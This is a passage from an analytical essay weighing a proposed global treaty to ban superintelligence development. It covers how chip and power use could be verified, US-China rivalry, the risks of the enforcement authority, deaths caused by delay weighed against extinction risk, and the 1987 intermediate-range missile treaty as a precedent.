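Critics' claim that nobody could verify a ban is partly true of small projects, but large ones would probably be hard to hide. About 1,600 H100 chips could exceed the treaty's upper limit on computing power in two weeks. They would cost around $50 million and use about as much electricity as 2,000 American homes, so a government could hide them in a warehouse. But exceeding the limit once would not produce a superintelligence. To use a thousand times the limit within a year, a project would need about 64,000 chips, worth $2 billion, and enough electricity for a small city. Satellites and power companies would probably detect a project of that size.

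Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching the largest projects, at least at first. This would get harder every year as AI methods improved, and forbidden research is much easier to hide than a data centre because it can be done in a notebook. A ban on computing power alone might last for years, but one meant to last for decades would also need the research rules to work.

The objection about rivals applies to a country that stops alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, someone would probably catch up within a couple of years. A joint ban enforced everywhere would not give China the lead, though the United States would lose the benefit of being ahead. As in the stag hunt between companies, each side needs confidence that the other will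 hold back, and inspections can provide some of that confidence. American voters might accept the bargain, since slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important.

A ban would also need a powerful authority to enforce it. Officials would track chips, question scientists and decide which research is legal, and a government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because it could leave an aligned superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is 50 years away, the world would accept the surveillance long before it faced the danger.

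The authority would be less like an AI ruler than it may seem, because people would run it, it would control one industry, and its members could dissolve it. But consent would still be a problem. The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, and Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a vote so that the council can act quickly. Brazilians, for example, would have no say in what the council forbids, just as they now have none in what American companies build. Giving other regions seats and requiring members to renew the treaty every few years would reduce this problem but slow the council somewhat.

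The most serious objection to a ban is that people would die waiting for superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, a ban that delayed it by ten years would mean about 200 million more deaths. But more than eight billion people are alive, so the ban would save about as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that ten years of research would achieve that, but for someone who puts it at 1%, the whole risk is smaller than the reduction required.

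This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that nothing else would prevent any of those deaths during a ban. The treaty would allow narrow medical AI, which could prevent some of them, so the actual number of deaths would probably be lower.

Mowshowitz knows of no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, and in *AI #197* (2026) he calls it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence. On this view, a ban should last at least until somebody can describe a future with superintelligence that people would want, but it need not last until every danger has gone.

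### Missiles that two rivals gave up

When Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

A treaty on AI chips would need governments to accept foreign inspectors at secret sites, and inspectors who could tell legal products from illegal ones. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but in 1987 they agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other inspect secret military sites. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors stayed at its gates for 13 years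 and could X-ray what came out. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah.

But the missiles were much easier to give up. They had no medical or commercial use, and each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A missile hidden in 1990 would have been no more dangerous in 2000, while a hidden collection of chips could do more each year as AI methods improved. Small violations also mattered less for missiles, because a few secret ones would not have decided a war, while one secret superintelligence might.

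The missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. American officials also cited China, which the treaty had never bound and which had built many missiles of the kind the other two countries had given up. A ban on superintelligence that left out a capable country would probably fail much sooner.
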